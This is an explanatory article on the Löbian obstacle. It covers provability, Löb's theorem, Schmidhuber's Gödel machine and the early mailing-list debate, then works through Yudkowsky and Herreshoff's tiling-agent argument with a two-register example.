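# The Löbian obstacle: why an agent that acts only on proofs cannot license a successor that uses the same theory

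## Proofs, provability and what it means to trust a reasoner

The Löbian obstacle is a limit on proof-based agents, machines that take an action only after proving from a fixed set of axioms that the action meets their goal. If the action is to build a copy of itself, such an agent cannot in general prove that the copy will act well, even though the copy would hold its actions to exactly the same standard. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It results from a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb, after whom it is named. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, still consider it the serious difficulty for agents that must prove their actions good.

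Suppose a machine controls the inlet valve of a water tank and may open the valve only after proving that the tank will not overflow. It can build a second controller, with faster hardware but the same axioms and the same rule, and hand over the valve. The first controller cannot work out in advance which settings the second will choose, because the second will find proofs that the first has not found. It therefore needs a general argument that the copy opens the valve only if it has proved that the tank will not overflow, and that whatever the copy has proved is true, so the tank will not overflow. The controller can easily establish the first premise by reading the copy's program, but it cannot prove the second, even if there is nothing wrong with the axioms and an engineer looking on sees no danger.

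### Theories, and proofs that a machine can check

A formal theory (here simply a theory) consists of axioms, which are its starting sentences, and rules of inference for deriving further sentences. For a theory to count as formal, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* requires a mechanical procedure for deciding whether a sentence is an axiom and another for deciding whether a step applies a rule correctly. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can check a proof line by line without understanding the sentences.

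Finding a proof is harder than checking one. A machine can generate all the proofs of a theory one after another and will eventually reach every sentence that has a proof, but if a sentence has none, the search may go on forever. When a theory T contains a proof of a sentence φ, logicians write T ⊢ φ and say that T proves φ, whether or not anyone has found the proof.

The standard examples are two theories, Peano arithmetic (PA) and Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice (ZFC). PA concerns the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. A few of its axioms give the basic rules for adding one, addition and multiplication. The rest express induction, the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There is one induction axiom for each property that the language can express, so there are infinitely many, but a machine can still recognise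 each one by its form. ZFC concerns sets and is far stronger. It suffices for all ordinary mathematics, and it proves everything PA proves once statements about numbers are translated into statements about sets.

Both theories can describe computer programs, though neither mentions valves or tanks. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* explains that this is possible because any theory with a modest amount of arithmetic can represent relations that a mechanical check can settle, such as whether a given program stops with a given output after a given number of steps. To let an agent reason about tanks as well, a designer can add axioms about them. The theorems below still apply to the enlarged theory, as long as a machine can recognise its axioms.

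### How arithmetic can express claims about proofs

In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to turn claims about proofs into claims about numbers. Each symbol gets a number. In a toy version, "0" gets 1 and "=" gets 2, so the formula 0 = 0 becomes the sequence 1, 2, 1. Using these numbers as exponents of successive primes packs the sequence into a single number, 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and factoring 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a sequence of formulas, so the numbers of its formulas can be combined into a single number in the same way. Any other code would also work, as long as encoding and decoding are mechanical.

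Whether a list of sentences proves a given sentence is now a question of whether two numbers stand in a certain relation, and calculation can settle it, much as it settles whether one number divides another. To claim that φ is provable is to claim that some number codes a proof of φ. This claim is a sentence of arithmetic, usually abbreviated □φ, or □_T φ when the theory must be named. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* warns that the notation is a little misleading, because φ looks like a part of □φ when only its code number occurs there. For instance, □(2 + 2 = 5) is the claim that a number with a rather complicated arithmetical property exists, and is not about the sum of 2 and 2.

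One has to keep T ⊢ φ apart from □φ. The first is a remark about T, which one makes from outside. The second is a sentence in the language of T, which T may or may not prove. For theories such as PA and ZFC three facts connect the two, and logicians call them the derivability conditions:

- If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

The first condition holds because every proof has a code number, and T can verify by calculation that the number codes a proof. The second means that T can prove that proofs can be chained together. The third is the first condition proved within T. Boolos (1994), in *Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem Explained in Words of One Syllable*, gives the example that one can prove that two plus two is four, prove that one can prove it, and so on without end. A theory can thus prove a good deal about its own proofs, but the conditions do not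 include the sentence □φ → φ, "if φ is provable, then φ".

### Using a theory and trusting it

Ordinary talk of trusting a theory covers attitudes that come apart under inspection.

The least demanding way to trust a theory is to use it, which means accepting the conclusion of each proof you check. If you check a proof in PA that 2 + 2 = 4, for example, you accept that 2 + 2 = 4. You don't need an opinion about PA as a whole. A short program that checks PA proofs and prints their last lines uses PA in this sense, even though it contains no claim about PA. A proof-based agent uses its theory in this sense by construction.

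Believing that a theory S is consistent goes further. S is consistent if it does not prove both a sentence and its negation. In classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction, so this is equivalent to S not proving a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1, written ⊥. The sentence Con(S) is therefore ¬□_S ⊥, "there is no proof of ⊥ in S". Someone who believes that PA is consistent and has seen the proof of 2 + 2 = 4 can conclude that PA does not prove that 2 + 2 is not 4. Believing that a theory is consistent is a belief about which proofs exist, and it does not imply that what the theory proves is true. If the tank's capacity is 400 litres and the controller's axioms give it as 500, the controller can let the tank overflow without ever proving a contradiction.

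The strongest of these attitudes is the belief that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true. Let φ be the unsettled claim that a certain equation has no solution in whole numbers. Someone who believes that PA is sound accepts, before seeing any proof, that if PA proves φ, then the equation has no solution. If a reliable colleague told them that a proof existed, they would accept φ without asking to read the proof. Someone who merely uses PA would have to see the proof before accepting φ.

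Soundness is also harder to write down than consistency. A single sentence stating that everything provable in S is true would need a definition of truth, but Alfred Tarski showed that no formula in the language of a consistent theory with enough arithmetic can define truth for that language. Logicians instead express soundness with a collection of sentences called the soundness schema, or a reflection principle, which contains □_S φ → φ for each sentence φ. When φ is ⊥, this gives □_S ⊥ → ⊥, which is equivalent to ¬□_S ⊥, or Con(S). Accepting the schema therefore means accepting Con(S) along with infinitely many other instances.

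### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem concerns that one instance. Let T be a theory that contains a sufficient amount of arithmetic, as PA and ZFC do. Then:

If T is consistent, T does not prove Con(T).

In Boolos's version, if one could prove that nobody can prove that two plus two is five, then one could also prove that two plus two is five, and mathematics would be "a lot of bunk". The same goes for any claim that a sentence has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so a proof in T that even one sentence is unprovable in T would amount to a proof that T is consistent.

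The theorem rules out a proof of Con(T) in T, but other theories may well supply one. ZFC proves that PA is consistent, and in 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved it using elementary reasoning plus a form of induction that extends beyond the natural numbers. A proof of Con(T) in T would not have been very reassuring anyway, since an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* points out that the theorem mainly removes the hope of using a weak theory to vouch for a strong one. If ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, then PA, which proves less, cannot prove the consistency of ZFC either.

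The theorem also shows that a theory of arithmetic can be consistent and wrong. An example is PA with the added axiom □_PA ⊥, which means "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it does not prove the negation of this axiom, so adding the axiom creates no contradiction. But the axiom is false, because it asserts that some number codes a PA proof of 0 = 1, and no such number exists.

Löb came to his theorem through a question that Leon Henkin had asked in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence that is equivalent to its own unprovability. Henkin asked about a sentence that is equivalent to its own provability: is it provable or not? Löb's answer, in 1955, was that it is. His paper also contains a more general result, which he credited to an anonymous referee, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy the referee was Henkin. This general result is what now goes by the name of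 Löb's theorem. For a theory T as before and any sentence φ in its language:

If T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

The converse of Löb's theorem is trivial, because if T proves φ, it also proves "if ψ, then φ" for any ψ. So T proves exactly those instances of its own soundness schema in which φ is already a theorem. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence and the three derivability conditions.

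To get Gödel's theorem back, put ⊥ for φ:

1. If T ⊢ □⊥ → ⊥, then T ⊢ ⊥. (This is Löb's theorem for ⊥.)
2. But □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(T); so if T proves Con(T), T is inconsistent.

### Why Löb's theorem is surprising

We can argue from outside PA that its axioms are true and its rules preserve truth, so all its theorems are true, but this argument cannot be carried out in PA. Most people who first meet the soundness schema expect a decent theory to prove it. Arbital's *Löb's theorem* describes the reasoning behind this expectation, which is that we trust PA and PA can express claims about its own proofs, so PA ought to be able to prove that whatever it proves is true. However, the argument for soundness needs a notion of truth that covers all the sentences of PA, and by Tarski's result the language of PA cannot define one. Adding such a notion, with axioms to govern it,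 produces a stronger theory whose own soundness is then in question.

The conditional □φ → φ means only that if φ is provable, then φ is true, so one might expect a reasoner to grant it even for a statement it has not yet proved. Assume that PA is consistent. If φ is 2 + 2 = 4, PA proves the conditional, but only because it proves φ. If φ is 2 + 2 = 5, PA refutes φ, so a proof of the conditional would yield a proof that 2 + 2 = 5 is unprovable, and therefore that PA is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out. One could perhaps have guessed these cases without Löb's theorem, which is more surprising when φ is unsettled, such as the claim that a particular equation has no solution. Although the conditional looks much weaker than φ, PA proves "if it is provable that the equation has no solution, then it has none" only if PA proves that the equation has no solution.

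None of this casts doubt on PA. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* stresses, everything provable in PA is true of the natural numbers, so every instance of the schema for PA is also true, although most are unprovable in PA. A machine that works in PA can still check a proof of φ and accept φ. But it cannot accept φ before it has a proof, on the general assumption that proofs in PA are reliable.

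The first controller needs this assurance for sentences φ that it has not yet proved when it must decide whether to build the copy, because the copy is worth building for the new proofs it will find. In the lecture notes *Gödel, Löb, and self-referential AI*, Grigoryan (2026) concludes that the first controller can prove "if it is provable that this action is safe, then it is safe" only where it can already prove that the action is safe, which is the work it meant to hand over to the copy.

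## How the problem was first stated for self-modifying AI

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has found a proof that the rewrite is useful. This was a serious design for a machine that acts on proofs, whereas the tank controller is a toy example. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss research institute IDSIA, named the machine after Gödel because it reasons about its own code, much as Gödel's sentences refer to themselves. A year later, Yudkowsky used it as his example when he first argued that Löb's theorem creates a problem for self-modifying AI.

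### The Gödel machine

A Gödel machine starts with two programs, a problem solver and a proof searcher. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The proof searcher looks for a proof that replacing the machine's software would raise its utility, a number that measures success. In the standard version, utility is the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life, given the information it has about its environment.

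The machine needs axioms about itself to prove anything about its replacement. In Schmidhuber's *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel* (2009), these axioms describe how the hardware changes state, which events bring rewards or costs, what the designer knows about the environment, the utility function, and the initial software in full. The machine also has the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. The axioms are part of the initial software, but that software can still include a full description of itself because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.

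The proof searcher runs many small programs that write proofs, and gives short programs a larger share of the time. Such a program has six special instructions. It can add an axiom to the proof, apply a rule of inference to two earlier lines, delete a line, or enter as a theorem something the machine has just read from its own memory. It can also put forward a piece of replacement code, called the switchprog. The sixth instruction checks whether the last line of the proof has the following form, which Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

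u(state at time t, with switchbit = 1) > u(state at time t, with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the utility function, and the switchbit is a single bit of memory. If the bit is 1, control passes to the switchprog at time t; otherwise the present software keeps running and searching. When the machine finds a target theorem before time t, it sets the bit to 1. The switchprog may then overwrite all the software, including the proof searcher.

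In an easy case, the machine gets the most reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, but its initial software is busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. With suitable axioms, there is a short proof that interrupting the set-up to start pressing the lever has higher utility than continuing it. The machine can prove this without calculating either utility.

Schmidhuber's main claim for the design is a Global Optimality Theorem: if the axioms are consistent, any switch the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to find a different switchprog later. Leaving the bit at 0 means continuing the search, so the utility of doing so already includes any better rewrites the search might find. A proof that switching now has higher utility therefore also shows that switching is better than waiting for those rewrites.

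The theorem must assume that the target theorems the machine proves are true. Consistency is too weak an assumption, because a false axiom about the hardware could lead even a consistent machine to prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. Whether the assumption is truth or consistency, the person arguing that the machine works well makes it, and the machine itself does not have to prove it.

In a later paper, also called *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber explains why the machine should be able to rewrite its proof searcher by comparing his design with two by Marcus Hutter whose proof searchers are fixed. Hutter's methods are optimal up to a constant factor or an added constant, but the constants can be enormous, and a fixed searcher can never reduce them. A Gödel machine could reduce them if it proved that the change was worth making. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must pass over every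 improvement whose usefulness it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because its time runs out. This did not trouble him much, since without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

He also considered what would stop a later rewrite from doing damage after the first had replaced the proof searcher. He answered that the machine makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is useful, taking all later changes into account. But those later changes depend on which proofs the new searcher will accept, so the machine may have to prove something about the reliability of those proofs.

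### The mailing-list discussion of 2004

Almost nine years before his paper with Herreshoff, Yudkowsky raised this point in October 2004 on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, under the heading "A difficulty with AI reflectivity". The discussion had begun by 19 October, when Michael Roy Ames (2004) quoted a remark of Yudkowsky's about Löb's theorem in a reply.

In a message of 21 October, Yudkowsky (2004) quoted him as claiming that before a Gödel machine can switch to a new proof verifier, it must prove that if the verifier accepts P, then P. This is the soundness schema from the previous section, applied to software.

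Two participants thought he was asking too much of the machine. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel suggested requiring only that whatever the new verifier accepts is either true or something the old verifier would have accepted. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, argued that the purpose of a new prover is speed, so the machine would have to prove only that the new prover proves the same theorems as the old one. He did not expect this to be a problem.

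Yudkowsky replied that the machine's criterion is higher expected utility, which doing the same thing faster does not guarantee. If the initial problem solver keeps pressing a button that gives the machine something like a painful electric shock, a program that does the same twice as fast delivers twice as many shocks. To count a faster verifier as an improvement, the machine must assume that the present verifier works, and Yudkowsky did not see how to add that assumption without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems.

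He sketched a possible repair in the same message. The machine could apply a separate test to changes in its verifier, and approve a new verifier if it accepts only proofs that the old one would accept. This test would not depend on whether the proofs are true. But the machine would no longer judge all changes by the same criterion. Some parts, such as the connection between the verifier and the rest, would also have to stay fixed, whereas Schmidhuber had claimed that the machine could rewrite everything. Yudkowsky warned that he had not worked the argument out formally and that it might contain a serious mistake.

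Dai answered that no separate test was needed, because a designer could choose the axioms so that the only way to prove a new verifier useful was to prove it equivalent to the old one and faster. On 22 October, Yudkowsky asked which axioms would do this. He knew of no formal system for proving facts about expected utility, let alone about the expected utility of a theorem prover that rewrites other programs. When Goertzel suggested that a system that tolerates contradictions would escape the limits of its axioms, Yudkowsky agreed that it would be good if one contradiction did not lead an AI to believe everything. But he saw no merit in inconsistency itself, since an inconsistent logic can prove false or useless conclusions as easily as true or useful ones.

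Ames made the more basic objection that people act with a reasonable level of doubt and check their conclusions against the world. A designer could build a machine that does the same, so the difficulty might arise only for someone who insists on complete proof. Yudkowsky wanted more than a repair for one design, and wrote that he had picked the Gödel machine to make a deeper problem clear. He was interested in an AI that could reconsider its own standards of proof, for example by weighing classical mathematics against intuitionistic mathematics, which rejects some classical forms of argument.

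The discussion contained the central idea and several of the later objections, but nobody had yet stated a precise criterion for action and proved that a machine following it could not approve its successor.

### From the 2011 talk to the 2013 paper

Yudkowsky returned to the problem in October 2011, in a talk on open problems at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to *AI reflection problem*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, much of the talk was about how an AI could prove things about its own proofs, and modify itself based on them, without losing some of its ability to do so. The post's writer had attempted several solutions, found each one badly wrong, and settled for summarizing the problem.

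In the comments, readers rediscovered the 2004 exchange, and some thought that Dai had already solved the problem. One commenter explained that Dai's proposal falls short because a machine that assumes its own consistency when judging actions could copy its theorem prover, but could not approve a copy of the decision rule that relies on this assumption. The machine cannot prove that actions which are good if it is consistent are good unconditionally.

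Another participant in the thread proposed leaving the proof searcher fixed and letting it improve only the program that acts in the world. The searcher could still find many easy speedups, and if self-modification was useful, it could install an acting program that modifies itself. Someone replied by asking whether the searcher would then have to reason about what that program might do to the searcher. A fixed prover is easier to analyse, but forbidding a machine to edit its own prover does not stop it from building another machine with a prover.

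The first item on Yudkowsky's list of open problems was how an AI could, despite Löb's theorem, replace itself with a successor that trusts as much mathematics as it does. On 18 August 2012 Benja Fallenstein published a LessWrong post, "An Angle of Attack on Open Problem #1", that described the problem and proposed a way around it. While still preparing a fuller account, Yudkowsky referred readers of his post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* to Fallenstein's description and to his own talk.

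Yudkowsky and Herreshoff did the original research, then refined it substantially with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano at a MIRI workshop in November 2012. Another workshop followed in April 2013. Christiano also devised a different approach, based on probabilistic logic. Yudkowsky introduced this approach in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*.

Yudkowsky released an early draft of *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* by 6 June 2013, announcing it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013). The draft was about 20,000 words long, was written for mathematicians, and had not been reviewed. Its title gave the problem its name. A tiling agent is one that approves the construction of agents very similar to itself, with similar goals, so that the pattern repeats across generations like tiles on a floor. The draft replaced the Gödel machine, which has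 many parts, with a much simpler agent, and specified a definite statement that the agent must prove before it builds a successor.

### What the authors claimed for it

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff said in a footnote that they did not expect the Löbian obstacle to prevent anyone from building AI, and that they were not proposing their formalism as a design. They wanted a simple model in which a sharp difficulty appears. In the abstract, they claimed technical methods for avoiding the obstacle but said that these only partly address the underlying puzzles. They also left open there how a self-modifying agent that works with probabilities should make decisions.

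The announcement also gives the reason for studying proofs. An AI that improves itself may change its own code many times, and a small independent chance of disaster at each change adds up. If the chance is one in a thousand, the AI has only about a 37 percent chance of getting through a thousand changes without disaster. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves some such chance every time, whereas with proofs from true axioms the risk lies mainly in the axioms and does not grow with the number of changes. Yudkowsky restricted this argument to certain kinds of change, made in the early stages and inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable. He considered the paper's formal logic a poor description of most of the world outside the chip.

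Yudkowsky compared the work to the theory of chess. A procedure for perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion in 1997. But someone who could not describe that procedure would be confused about the game and have little hope of building a practical player. He admitted that he could not be certain that self-modifying AI was similar in this respect.

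### First reactions

One commenter on the announcement had thought that MIRI was stalling and spending its money on "Harry Potter fanfiction and popular science books", and was glad to see technical research. Others asked what should count as self-modification, since any agent that learns changes itself to some degree. One answer was that the interesting agents are those that can examine how they will change and have reasons to expect the change to improve their decisions.

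The most persistent critic questioned whether the model had anything to do with future AI. He wrote that one could equally well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, and that there might be ten billion models about as likely to be right. He thought it would be better to wait until the form of advanced AI was clearer, and meanwhile to get good people into positions of influence. Yudkowsky replied that he would welcome a paper about an economy that builds another economy with the same basic prices. He argued that an exact model lets people say exactly what it cannot do, and said he would count a list of five important properties missing from his own as significant progress. His reply is a good defence of starting with a simple model, but it does not answer the critic's question of whether AI is likely to resemble this one.

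In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) credited the Löbian obstacle to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff and studied agents they described as very similar to Gödel machines. They expected an advanced AI to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its design alone, and wanted to show that it could justify such minor changes. In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) found the same difficulty in the most popular axiom systems for knowledge and belief, which philosophers, game theorists and computer scientists use to model rational agents.

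## The proof a parent needs before it may build a successor

Each agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper has a goal G, which an outcome either satisfies or doesn't, and a criterion of action, which is the statement the agent must prove before it may act. This model is simple enough that one can write down everything an agent must prove before building another agent and see which step is missing.

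### A world with two registers

The agent that does the building is A1, and the machine it may build is A0. The numbers count down to A0, the last in the line, so that an A2 that builds A1 can be added. The agents' world is closed, deterministic and fully known, and A1's axioms describe its rules correctly. The world also contains parts from which A1 can assemble A0, as an engineer assembles a computer from transistors whose behaviour she knows.

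Suppose this world contains two registers, memory cells that each hold a whole number and start at 0. The goal is a sum of 8 and a product of 12, which only 2 and 6 satisfy, in either order. A0 can act once, by writing a number into each register at the same time, or leave both alone. Success pays $20, untouched registers pay $0, and any other setting costs $1000. A machine that always writes something and is right 95 percent of the time loses $31 on average, and would have to be right about 98 percent of the time to break even.

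The dollar amounts explain why one would insist on proof, but they don't appear in the proofs. As Hibbard (2014) points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, these agents do not maximize utility. They accept any action that provably leads to the goal.

Because the world follows fixed rules, we can treat it as a computer program. Claims about the registers then become claims about numbers, which even a theory as weak as PA can express.

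### What A0 must prove

Let T0 be the theory in which A0 reasons. Let b stand for one of A0's possible actions and, inside formulas, for the sentence "A0 takes this action". A0's criterion of action is then:

A0 does b only if T0 ⊢ b → G.

The proof for writing 2 and 6 is short. If A0 writes 2 and 6, the registers hold 2 and 6, because nothing else in the world writes to them. Since 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, the goal holds. The numbers 3 and 5 have the right sum, but their product is 15. If T0 is sound, it therefore contains no proof that writing them leads to the goal, and A0 will not write them.

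The criterion forbids actions that A0 has not proved good, but it does not guarantee that A0 will act. A0 may search slowly, or search in the wrong places and never find the short proof.

### What A1 learns by reading A0's program

A1 is subject to the same kind of rule. Let a be A1's action of building A0, and let T1 be the theory in which A1 reasons. If A1 had the same criterion as A0, it would have to find a proof in T1 of a → G.

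It can begin by reading A0's program. Suppose that every signal to the registers has to pass through a proof checker. The checker receives a proposed action together with a proposed proof, goes through the proof line by line, and lets the signal through only if the proof is valid and ends in the sentence b → G for that action. A1 can therefore prove:

a → for every b, (b → □_T0 (b → G)).

In words, if A1 builds A0, then A0 takes an action only if T0 contains a proof that the action leads to the goal.

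A1 does not need to understand how A0 comes up with its proposals. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares 2014), a MIRI report with a later version of the argument, divides such an agent into a suggester and a verifier. The suggester searches for pairs of an action and a proof, and the verifier carries out the action if the proof is valid. The suggester can be far too complicated for A1 to analyse, as long as A1 can prove that the verifier never acts on an invalid proof. The successor can even have a different architecture from its parent, provided the parent can prove that it either acts on valid proofs or does what it would do by default.

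This part of the argument is ordinary program verification. The checker is a short program, and a theory with enough arithmetic can prove that the checker rejects every invalid proof.

### The step from a proof to a fact

So far A1 has a result about which proofs exist, while the goal is about what the registers hold. To connect the two, A1 needs the following for every action b:

□_T0 (b → G) → (b → G).

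That is, if T0 contains a proof that the action leads to the goal, then the action does lead to the goal.

A0's program guarantees only that A0 has a valid proof in T0, and whether the conclusion is true depends on the axioms. This gap is easy to miss, because anyone who reads the program infers truth from proof without noticing. Suppose T0 included the mistaken axiom that the first register always stores one more than the number written into it. A0 could then prove that writing 1 and 6 leads to the goal, and the verifier would correctly accept the proof as valid in T0. A0 would write 1 and 6, the registers would hold 1 and 6, and the mistake would cost $1000, even though everything A1 had learned about how the program works was correct.

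The missing statement is the instance of the soundness schema for T0 in which φ is the sentence b → G for a particular action. If each register can hold any number from 0 to 99, A0 has 10,000 possible writes, and A1 needs 10,000 instances of the schema. If the registers have no upper limit, no finite list of instances is enough. A1 then needs a version that covers all the actions at once. One can number the actions 0, 1, 2 and so on, and require for each formula φ with a gap for a number:

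T1 ⊢ for every n, □_T0 φ(n) → φ(n).

The register argument uses this schema with φ(n) as "if A0 takes action number n, then the goal holds". Soares's report has a premise of the same form, where the successor has finitely many possible observations and actions, so a single number n can stand for an observation-action pair.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's derivation uses the truth of b → G. Hibbard describes the requirement as a proof that the successor's theory is consistent, but consistency doesn't guarantee that b → G is true, since the theory with the mistaken axiom about the first register can be consistent.

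In such a small example, A1 can avoid the missing step. It could simulate A0, observe that A0 writes 2 and 6, and check the sum and the product. It could also build a machine without a theorem prover that adds and multiplies the two numbers before writing them, and stops if the results are not 8 and 12. A1 can verify that machine without assuming that provable statements are true.

These workarounds fail in the cases the model is meant to cover. Simulating the successor means doing all its thinking in advance, so A1 gains nothing by building it. Checking an action directly works only if a short calculation can settle whether the action meets the goal. If the goal is that a tank never overflows, no finite number of checks covers the whole future, so the successor needs a general proof. The parent must then know that if the successor proves an action meets the goal, the action does meet it.

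### Why the argument needs a default outcome

Suppose A1 had the missing step. It could then prove that any action A0 takes leads to the goal, but it still could not prove that building A0 leads to the goal, because A0 may take no action at all. If A0 never writes anything, the registers stay at 0 and the goal fails. Yet "if A0 writes this pair of numbers, the goal holds" is still true for every pair, because "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false.

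To prove that A0 will act, A1 would have to show that T0 contains a suitable proof and that A0's search will reach it. The obvious way to show that a proof exists is to find it, but then A1 could write the numbers itself. A suitable proof may also not exist. If the product had to be 13 instead of 12, no two whole numbers would satisfy the goal, and a well-built A0 would never write anything.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff solve this by bringing in the default outcome ∅, the harmless result that follows if the successor never acts. In the example, ∅ means that both registers still hold 0. A1's criterion of action becomes:

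A1 does a only if T1 ⊢ a → (∅ ∨ G),

where ∨ means "or". The two outcomes that the criterion allows pay $0 and $20. Every outcome that costs $1000 is neither ∅ nor G, so A1 may not build A0 until it has proved that none of these can result.

A1 must also prove that if it builds A0 and A0 never acts, the result is ∅. This requires, for example, that assembling A0 does not disturb the registers and that switching it on does not send them a stray signal. The closed-world assumption helps here, since without it another machine could change the registers while A0 was still searching.

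The new criterion also allows A1 to build something useless. A1 can prove that a box of parts that does nothing leads to ∅, so it may build one. The criterion protects only against harm, so the designer has to make sure that A1 looks for successors with a good chance of success. The criterion also assumes that inaction is safe. If A0 were the only controller of a tank that was already filling, an idle A0 would let the tank overflow, so inaction would not be a harmless default.

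### The argument written out

For the two registers, the complete argument that A1 would have to find in T1 goes as follows:

1. If A1 builds A0, then A0 writes a pair of numbers only if T0 contains a proof that writing this pair gives a sum of 8 and a product of 12. (A1 proves this by reading A0's program.)
2. For every pair, if T0 contains a proof that writing it gives a sum of 8 and a product of 12, then writing it does give a sum of 8 and a product of 12. (A1 cannot yet justify this.)
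3. So if A1 builds A0 and A0 writes a pair, the registers end up with a sum of 8 and a product of 12. (This follows from lines 1 and 2.)
4. If A1 builds A0 and A0 writes nothing, both registers stay at 0. (A1 proves this from A0's program and the rules of the world.)
5. So if A1 builds A0, the outcome is ∅ or G. (This follows from lines 3 and 4, since A0 either writes a pair or writes nothing.)

Line 5 is what A1's criterion requires. A1 can prove lines 1 and 4 by inspecting a program and a simple world, and lines 3 and 5 follow by elementary logic. Only line 2 depends on whether the theorems of T0 are true.

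### The same argument one level up

Suppose another agent, A2, may build A1. A1 can write to the registers itself or build other machines, and the model doesn't distinguish between the two. By reading A1's program, A2 can prove that if A1 takes an action c, then T1 contains a proof of c → (∅ ∨ G). If A2 can also prove the soundness schema for T1, it can conclude that c leads to ∅ or G. If A1 takes no action, the registers stay at 0, which is ∅. A2 can then conclude that building A1 leads to ∅ or G, which is enough to meet A2's own criterion.

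The criterion therefore has to change only once, from G to "∅ or G". An A3 could reason about A2 in the same way, and so on for higher agents. A0 can use the weaker criterion too, because the only additional write it allows is 0 and 0, which changes nothing. All the agents can then follow one rule, and A2 can approve A1 without knowing whether A1 will build anything or what A0 would look like. But each parent must supply line 2 for its own successor, so A1 must prove that T0 is sound and A2 must prove that T1 is sound.

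### Utilities, and construction that may fail

Soares relaxes two assumptions that might seem to cause the trouble, the all-or-nothing goal and the perfectly predictable world. His proof has the same structure as one that he and Fallenstein had already given. His agents work with expected utility, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. Each agent follows a fallback policy by default, and it may take another action only after proving that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's.

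To license a successor, the parent must prove that the successor departs from its own fallback only on the basis of a proof, that this fallback is at least as good as the parent's, and that the build action installs the intended program. The fallback plays the role of ∅. The soundness schema for the successor's theory is still a separate premise, and using probabilities does not remove it.

Soares also allows for construction that sometimes fails. The parent must then prove that building is at least as good as its own fallback even if the successor, when properly built, never does better than the successor's fallback. For the registers, let both fallbacks be to leave them alone, and suppose that in 1 percent of cases a faulty assembly produces a machine that writes random wrong numbers. A1 can then guarantee only

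0.01 × (−$1000) + 0.99 × $0 = −$10,

which is worse than the $0 for doing nothing, so this proof does not let A1 build A0. If every properly built A0 in fact found 2 and 6, building would be worth $9.80 on average. A1 cannot count on the $20, however, since it has not proved that A0 will find the numbers. If a faulty assembly instead leaves a dead machine that writes nothing, the guaranteed value is $0 and A1 may go ahead.

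Soares gives Botworld as an example of a world in which a parent can prove these premises. Botworld is a simulated grid that he and Fallenstein designed, where robots can build and program other robots. He stresses that the parent must be able to prove the premises in its own theory, including the soundness of the theory its successor uses, and that it is not enough for them to be true.

### A parent in set theory with a successor in arithmetic

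For some pairs of theories, the parent can prove line 2. Let A0 reason in PA and A1 in ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice. ZF can carry out the argument for the soundness of PA that PA itself cannot, in four steps:

1. ZF proves that there is a set containing exactly the natural numbers, and it defines addition and multiplication on this set.
2. ZF uses the set to define truth for sentences of arithmetic. The definition starts with equations between particular numbers and works upwards. For example, "φ and ψ" is true if φ and ψ are both true, and "for every n, φ(n)" is true if φ(n) is true for every member of the set.
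3. ZF proves that all the axioms of PA are true. The induction axioms are the interesting case. Suppose that 0 has a property and that n + 1 has it whenever n does, but that some numbers lack it. Then there is a smallest number without the property. It cannot be 0, so it is n + 1 for some n that does have the property, which is a contradiction.
4. ZF proves that each rule of inference leads from true sentences to true sentences. Therefore every line of every PA proof is true, including the last.

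Tarski's theorem does not rule this out, because the language of sets defines truth for a different language, that of arithmetic. For every formula φ of arithmetic, ZF also proves that φ(n) is true in the defined sense exactly when φ(n) holds. It therefore proves "for every n, □_PA φ(n) → φ(n)", the schema that A1 needs.

Since the world of the registers is a computation, "if A0 writes this pair, the sum is 8 and the product is 12" is a formula of arithmetic. Line 2 is therefore a theorem of ZF, the rest of the argument holds, and A1 may build A0. If A0's search then finds the short proof about 2 and 6, A0 writes them and earns the $20. A1's argument does not mention 2 or 6, and it would be just as valid if the product had to be 13, though A0 would then never act.

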